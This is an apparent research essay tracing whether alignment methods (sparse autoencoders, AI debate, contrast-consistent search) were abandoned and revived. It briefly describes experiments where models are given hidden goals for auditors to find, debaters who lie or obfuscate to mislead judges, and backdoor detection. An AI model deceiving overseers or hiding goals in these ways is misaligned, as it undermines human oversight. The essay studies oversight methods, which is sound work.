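### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who had helped develop SAEs, published a defence of the ambitious goal within days, stressing that it was his personal opinion. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by adding print statements, each of which reveals only a little, and real understanding to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He argued that real understanding should also be more durable, because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when a new kind of model will break it.

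Gao also thinks ambitious research already has good ways to measure progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. His group can now explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group does this by training new models that are easier to understand, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. He acknowledges that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

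Gao is defending a goal rather than SAEs. His preferred method is to build simpler models from scratch, and he also recommends splitting up a model's weights, as Lee Sharkey's group does. A researcher could therefore agree with Gao about everything and still stop working on SAEs, while someone who accepts the pragmatic vision could use an SAE every week to look for surprises. A researcher's side in this argument therefore doesn't show whether they have abandoned SAEs.

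The readers who replied to Gao mostly wanted researchers to keep pursuing several approaches. One hoped that people would diversify, and was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different things. Another liked most of the ambitious projects but thought no human could fully understand a large model, because it has too much detail to hold in one's head. A third thought a project should count as promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

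Nanda's team also wants its work to pay off within ten years, so the two sides disagree less about how long they can wait than about what should justify continuing a project in the meantime. The pragmatic team aims for a sign of success within two weeks and, without a suitable task, would extend the deadline only once, although it accepts that some areas need longer. Under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The reply in the post is that knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them. I find that persuasive for most projects, but a rule that stops work on bad ideas within a month will also stop work on good ideas that need a year.

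In 2026, a critic raised a different objection, that looking inside a model takes extra work and the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of methods that skip it. The critic predicted that projects that improve a score would survive, while projects that only teach people something about the model would gradually disappear. The critic's example was a new technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the description can include things that aren't in the activations, so it may be useful without being a reliable explanation.

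Nanda's team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to find it. Even this test had a weakness, because the second group could search training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, and so could find the goal with what was partly a clever search engine.

The criticism matters for SAEs because their best use, noticing things nobody was looking for, is the hardest to score. Researchers can measure that a probe finds 95 of 100 harmful requests, but they have no such list to compare an unexpected discovery with. If funders and mentors accept only results with a score, they will tend to undervalue discovery. They could allow for this by running more tests with hidden goals, ideally without the suspicious documents.

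### Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire

Anthropic seems to have kept using SAEs. Nanda's team describes how Jack Lindsey's five-person group there investigates strange behaviour by combining features, probes, steering and partly written answers until it works out the cause. The group used this kind of approach to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. SAEs were still useful for the rest of the work, even though a simple steering method beat them on one task.

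Some of Anthropic's research has also moved to relatives of SAEs. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by 27 researchers on the 2025 list, uses transcoders that span several layers to follow a model's reasoning from one step to the next. The survey counts this as sparse coding, but a search for "sparse autoencoder" might miss it.

The reports that companies publish with new models would be the best place to check whether this continued in 2026. If auditors still used SAE features on the newest Claude models, that would be strong evidence of absorption. Nobody seems to have counted such uses in the 2026 reports, so my view of Anthropic rests mostly on work from 2025.

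OpenAI is harder to judge. The survey lists two of its researchers, Gao and Dan Mossing, under sparse coding, so OpenAI hadn't left the area by November 2025. Gao's latest project builds sparse models directly, which looks like a move from SAEs to a different way of reaching the same goal, but one researcher's project isn't enough to show what the whole company is doing.

In mid-2025, Goodfire presented SAEs and transcoders as proof that interpretability could work without labels and improve with more computing power. It had applied its techniques to Evo 2, a genome model, and found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations. It was also developing methods that work on weights. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its optimism is to be expected. Still, it made this statement after the negative results, and nothing in the statement suggests that the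 company was abandoning SAEs. The statement is not evidence of how much Goodfire relied on them in 2026.

The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, may also be getting their own SAE tools. *SAEVerbalizer* cites *Qwen-Scope*, which is about turning sparse features into development tools.

### Universities and independent researchers

Most of the recent growth seems to have come from language-processing researchers, many of whom have aims that have little to do with alignment. One group in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey uses an SAE to remove information about which language a text is in from a multilingual search system, so that a query in one language can more easily find a relevant document in another. Others use SAEs to study grammar, classify texts or fix answers that irrelevant documents have made worse.

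In work relevant to safety, researchers have used SAEs to strengthen refusals, remove knowledge and find backdoors. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence structure affects safety training, calls SAEs "a common interpretability tool" for discovering features without labels. The researchers who wrote it evidently don't regard the method as discredited.

They also know about the objections. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of SAEs "remains debated" and then trains two kinds of SAE for its experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and trying direct steering before using an SAE. They think SAEs make more sense when a reusable set of features helps with discovery or with many different questions. Their view is close to Nanda's, but the two aren't independent because their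 survey draws on some of the same experiments.

Negative results have kept appearing. One 2026 benchmark tested ways of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means, which had already beaten SAEs in AxBench, scored 84.5, while the same method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods' best settings used different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. Although the result adds to the case against SAEs for steering, academics continued to publish on them. This might be healthy persistence, or it might be the habit, found in studies of other sciences, of staying with familiar work.

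Academics can accept a negative result without dismissing the whole field, as Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who co-wrote AxBench, does in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and he prefers to judge interpretability claim by claim. He concedes that the field has not come close to making AI safer yet and advises it to "diversify away from AI safety". If academics follow that advice, the number of SAE papers could keep rising while fewer of them deal with alignment.

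There is hardly any evidence on whether independent alignment researchers abandoned SAEs. They can download DeepMind's SAEs for free, and the website that hosts the demo of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) still offers SAE evaluations. But the site added newer tools in 2026, including one for describing activations in natural language, and nobody has published figures on which tools people use. Independent researchers depend most on short grants and on mentors' interests, so they may have abandoned SAEs even if everyone else kept using them.

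### Which groups left?

| Group | What fits best | Confidence | What would change my mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's team | Reduction in research, with SAEs kept as a tool | High | A major new project to improve SAEs |
| Anthropic | Absorption | Moderate | Audits from 2026 that don't use SAE features |
| OpenAI | Perhaps reduction | Low | Several new SAE papers from its researchers |
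| Goodfire | Absorption alongside newer methods | Low for 2026 | Products that no longer use SAEs |
| Universities | Growth in papers | Moderate | A full count showing a fall in new preprints |
| Independent researchers | Unknown | None | Almost any survey of what they work on |

None of the groups with usable evidence abandoned SAEs between March 2025 and October 2026, so "collective exit" is the wrong name for what happened, even if many people changed their opinion of the method.

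Some alignment researchers could still have left SAE work without lowering these numbers. Suppose 40 of 75 alignment researchers stopped working on SAEs, while 60 people in university language departments started. Total activity would have grown, but alignment would have lost more than half its SAE researchers. The newcomers might improve the method, but few of them would be looking for deception.

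Somebody could check this fairly easily by tracking people instead of papers. The 2025 list names each output's authors, so one could look up what they published in 2026, allow for those who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and ask the rest why they had stayed with sparse autoencoders or left. The nine researchers who were first authors on the papers Nanda co-wrote would be a good place to start, because they had the closest connection to a leader who changed his mind.

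## Have abandoned alignment methods come back?

Tracking SAE researchers would show who stopped working on the method, but it is too early to say whether they were wrong to stop. Older cases are easier to judge. OpenAI's researchers stopped working on debate by early 2021, and three years later other groups showed that it could work with language models. Contrast-consistent search, a way of finding out what a model believes, faced a serious objection in 2023 and has had no similar revival.

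### A game that should favour the truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because good debaters will focus on the point that matters most.

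The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes are below a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

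In complexity theory, a judge who checks a proposed answer can handle the problems in the class NP. With a debate, the same judge can handle those in PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger and includes perfect play in many board games. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Language models were too weak to argue in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to test debate. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

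### The flaw that neither side can find

OpenAI then tested debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019, when Irving was still part of the group. People who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who didn't.

Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of an argument, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The team then let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, who wouldn't know which meaning would be convenient later. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer instead.

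No change to the rules stopped one of the tricks, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described in December 2020. This example follows their method. Two engineers know from experience that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry, but one of them wants the judge to believe it will hold. Neither knows whether its steel is high-grade, and both put the chance at 50%. The liar makes two claims:

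1. The steel is high-grade.
2. If the steel is high-grade, the bridge will hold.

Together these two claims imply that the bridge will hold, so one of them must be false. If the steel is high-grade, the second claim is false. If it isn't, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Neither the honest engineer nor the liar can say which claim is false.

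The liar now defends each claim with two more, using a new fact that is also 50% likely as far as anyone knows. To defend the first claim, that the steel is high-grade, the liar might say that if the steel came from the northern mill, it is high-grade, and that if this rule is true, the steel is high-grade. If the steel is low-grade and came from that mill, the rule is false. If it is low-grade and came from somewhere else, the rule counts as true, but the other new claim is false. The liar defends the second original claim in the same way, with a different unknown fact. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false, and a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

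The honest engineer can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 steps. So the liar wins the first debate if the judge trusts long arguments in which nobody can find a mistake, and wins the second if the judge distrusts them.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no obvious way to tell such arguments from honest ones. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check or could survive a few mistakes. They now hoped debate could reach the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA roughly covers conclusions whose whole argument the debaters could write down for the judge.

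The evidence was weaker than this conclusion suggests. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the team had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments and been convinced enough to move on. She called the work "really not very solid" and hoped somebody would test it properly. The team hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other physicists to see if they could find the flaws. Some of the physics problems were deliberately confusing, so experts might do better in a field they knew thoroughly.

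### Why OpenAI's researchers moved on

Barnes and Christiano announced their next direction in the same post as the negative result. They were considering "learning the prior", a method meant for knowledge that comes from patterns in data rather than step-by-step reasoning. In Barnes's example, every husky in the training photos is standing in snow, so a model might learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. With the new method, people would judge possible written rules for recognising huskies and mark down the one about snow as implausible.

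The departures came just afterwards. Amodei's became public at the end of December 2020, and commenters on the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* named ten others who were leaving. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He left at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In April, Barnes was still at OpenAI but no longer working on debate. Irving had moved to DeepMind by mid-2022, and possibly much earlier.

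The departures are a poor explanation for Barnes's decision, because she gave up debate but kept her job. She also told AXRP that she had mostly not expected anyone to train AI by debate, and that she thought Christiano hadn't either. They studied it because it was easier to test on people than iterated amplification, a related plan in which a person splits a task into parts and hands them to a model. The two methods have much the same weaknesses, so finding a deep problem with debate taught them much of what they wanted to know. The departures may explain why nobody else at OpenAI took over the work, but I haven't found direct evidence for that.

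Geoffrey Irving kept working on debate while he waited for better tools. Asked at the start of AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) what had happened to debate, he answered, "I'm still doing that stuff." His team at DeepMind had trained a model to support its claims with quotations, so that a debate could end in a fact the judge could check, and had used one model to find another's mistakes. He had not yet built a system that could hold a long debate.

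Barnes and Christiano probably stopped mostly because of the obfuscation result, and debates between AI systems had to wait mostly because the models were too limited. The departures had little effect that anyone can document. "Abandoned" is a slightly misleading word for debate, because its main inventor never stopped working on it.

### Debate with language models

The first results with language models were discouraging. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2022 study in which people took a hard multiple-choice test after reading AI-written arguments for different answers. They did no better than people who had no help.

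Researchers at New York University and Anthropic kept working on debate. A talk about their programme, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, calls it a "fork" of earlier ideas, especially the 2018 paper. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also builds on that paper and thanks Irving, among many others.

In February 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues published the first strong positive result for debate. Two models read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A weaker model judged the debate without access to the story, though in some versions it saw verified quotations. Quanta Magazine reports that these judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who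 answered without help.

Five months later, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. It compared debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong while the judge asks it questions.

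Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. It also beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies.

Consultancy can be a weak baseline for debate. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of work, the AI judge in one earlier experiment agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, that judge will be right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is right and 10% of the cases where it is wrong, which is 50% overall. Some of debate's advantage in that experiment may therefore have come from the judge agreeing with the consultant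 too readily. In a follow-up, researchers led by Samuel Arnesen trained a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win. Debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

These experiments show that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but they barely address the problem that Barnes and Christiano found. A debater who can quote the story can often refute a lie with one sentence, but one sentence can refute the argument about the bridge only if somebody knows which of the 1,024 claims is false.

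### A partial answer to obfuscation

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the problem directly with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the smaller claims, not find a mistake. The prover then has to say which probabilities are too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

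In the bridge example, the honest engineer could be the estimator and say that each of the 1,024 claims is about 99.9% likely to be true, but that at least one is almost certainly false. To win, the liar would have to show that some of these estimates are wrong. The liar doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the honest engineer no longer loses for failing to find it.

But when the honest debater is the prover, the guarantee holds only if they have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much if the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Barnes and Christiano made a similar exception for robust arguments in 2020. Some true claims may have only fragile arguments, and the protocol doesn't help with those. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes another protocol, credits prover-estimator debate with "progress" on the problem, and that seems fair.

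### The state of debate in 2026

Debate is still a small research area. The yearly Shallow Review survey listed six outputs on it for 2025, compared with 44 on sparse coding. But researchers keep producing new work on it and are now asking more specific questions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) is about using debate in training. To reward a stronger model for correct answers, a weak judge has to recognise them. The paper compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, in subjects where researchers can verify the answers, and finds that debate helped. It doesn't test whether this training would make a model honest on questions nobody can verify.

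Judges who already know the answer can make debate look effective, which is a problem for much of the earlier evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) therefore adjusts for what judges believed before the debate. Without that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

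If the paper's main finding holds up, weaker models are a poor substitute for human judges, and experiments that used them may have underestimated how much debate helps people. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 76% result from 2024. Those judges couldn't read the story and started not far above chance, so they had much more to gain from a debate.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a risk that remains even when the judge reaches the right verdict. The debaters still choose which true facts the judge sees and how to present them. For example, a debate might correctly establish that a drug harms one patient in 1,000, but the details the debaters choose could leave the judge far too worried about it or not worried enough. The 2018 proposal was mainly about whether the truth would win, so this objection differs from the old one.

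### Did the gap cost anything?

Researchers were probably right to wait before testing debate between language models. Julian Michael, a New York University researcher who works on debate, told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues had made their models debate well enough for an effect to show up. The same experiment would probably have failed in 2021. People might then have blamed debate instead of the weak models, and the method could have taken longer to recover.

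However, some of the work didn't need better models. Prover-estimator debate is mathematics, and it appeared four and a half years after the problem it addresses. In 2021 Barnes was already hoping that somebody with the right background would tidy up the theory. Asking ten physicists to look for the flaws in the team's arguments didn't require a better model either. Two or three people, the kind of small minority worth keeping under Kitcher's model, could have worked on these questions in the meantime.

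We can't know whether researchers would have found the answer sooner without the pause. Brown-Cohen and Irving's work on the theory of debate started well before 2025, so research didn't stop for the whole period. I guess that the pause delayed theoretical progress by a year or two and did very little other harm.

### Contrast-consistent search

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to extract all of a model's knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a method with a similar aim, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on the model's internal activations without labels for which answers are true. Training without labels would be very useful for questions whose answers nobody knows.

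CCS turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The model reads both, and the probe converts its activations into two probabilities of being true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". Before training, CCS adjusts the activations so that the probe can't simply detect which word the statement contains. It then trains the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

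- Consistency: (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))². The two probabilities should add up to 1, since one of the statements is true and the other is false.
- Confidence: min(*p*₊, *p*₋)². The smaller probability should be close to 0. Otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent.

| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
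| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers hoped that few things in a model besides truth would behave this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that many could. For example, a probe could depend only on whether the question mentions a banana. If it does, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", and if it doesn't, the probe gives the reverse. Both terms are always zero, so the probe gets a perfect score without detecting which answers are true. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the question.

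This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words to the end of texts, the probe often learned to detect those words, and when they added a character's opinion, it could learn that instead. They concluded that existing methods of this kind find the most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge. They also hypothesized that future unsupervised methods would have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

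At least one group tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately before training the probe. If the texts with the irrelevant word form one cluster and the rest form another, the adjustment removes the difference between them. This made the probes less sensitive to irrelevant features, but it didn't solve the problem of simulated characters.

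There seems to be no count of how many people worked on CCS before and after 2023, so I can't say how fast they left. But work toward its goal clearly continued. For 2025, the Shallow Review survey listed nine outputs on extracting a model's hidden knowledge and eleven on detecting lies and deception. Researchers can also train ordinary probes on statements they know to be true or false, which gives the probe information that CCS lacked, though the probe may not work on questions beyond human knowledge. Still, abandoning CCS for these alternatives looks justified.

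### Telling the two exits apart

One way to predict whether an objection will last might be to ask whether it applies to a method's basic idea or only to one version of it. The objection to CCS applied to the basic idea, because the two terms in its loss could not single out truth however well somebody trained the probe. The objection to debate now looks more specific to one version, because it depended on a rule requiring the honest side to find the mistake.

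But hardly anyone could have known that in December 2020. Barnes and Christiano had tried several changes to the rules without success, and they thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well. The problem also seemed to contradict debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. I think it would have been more useful at the time to ask what would have to change for the objection to disappear. Debate needed either new rules or a restriction to robust arguments. CCS needed extra information about which feature was the truth, and using that information makes it not quite the same method.

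It also matters whether anybody kept working on the method, and what they found. Irving's group and others kept working on debate and eventually got better results. The attempt to repair CCS solved only the easier part of the problem, which is some evidence that people were right to abandon the method. Zachary Kenton and Rohin Shah helped write both the critique of CCS and the 2024 tests of debate, so they evidently weren't following a general fashion for or against ambitious oversight methods.

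A revival should also rest on something new. Debate's did, since the models of 2018 could not have produced the 2024 accuracies, and the 2025 protocol came with a proof. A revival driven by fashion would bring more papers and funding while the old objection went unanswered. This happened to a small extent with debate in 2024, when the experiments attracted attention without testing long, obfuscated arguments. That year's reading-comprehension results were a good reason to study debate again, but they did not yet suggest that Barnes and Christiano had been wrong about such arguments.

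### The methods that left no record

Two cases are far too few to support a general rule, and they aren't a fair sample. Debate was well documented even before it came back, because Barnes and Christiano wrote up their negative result and AXRP interviewed Barnes in 2021 and Irving in 2022. After the 2024 results, Quanta Magazine retold its history. A method that never returns is less likely to be documented this well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers abandon 20 methods and four return. All four are well documented, but only three of the other 16 are. A historian would find seven cases and conclude that 57% of abandoned methods return, when the true figure is 20%.

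Iterated amplification may be one of the less visible cases. A reader of the *Debate update* post asked in the comments whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason that interest in amplification had apparently fallen so much over three years, but nobody replied. Learning the prior, which Barnes and Christiano turned to next, is also hard to trace. By April 2021 Barnes wasn't really working on that either, and she said they had no version that seemed likely to work.

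The missing cases could also include mistakes of the opposite kind, because a good method that lost its last researcher would leave the same faint record as a bad one. To find out how often that happens, somebody would have to list the alignment methods of, say, 2020 and trace each one to the present, including those nobody has mentioned since. If a method that disappeared had a key experiment, it might be worth rerunning that experiment on a current model.
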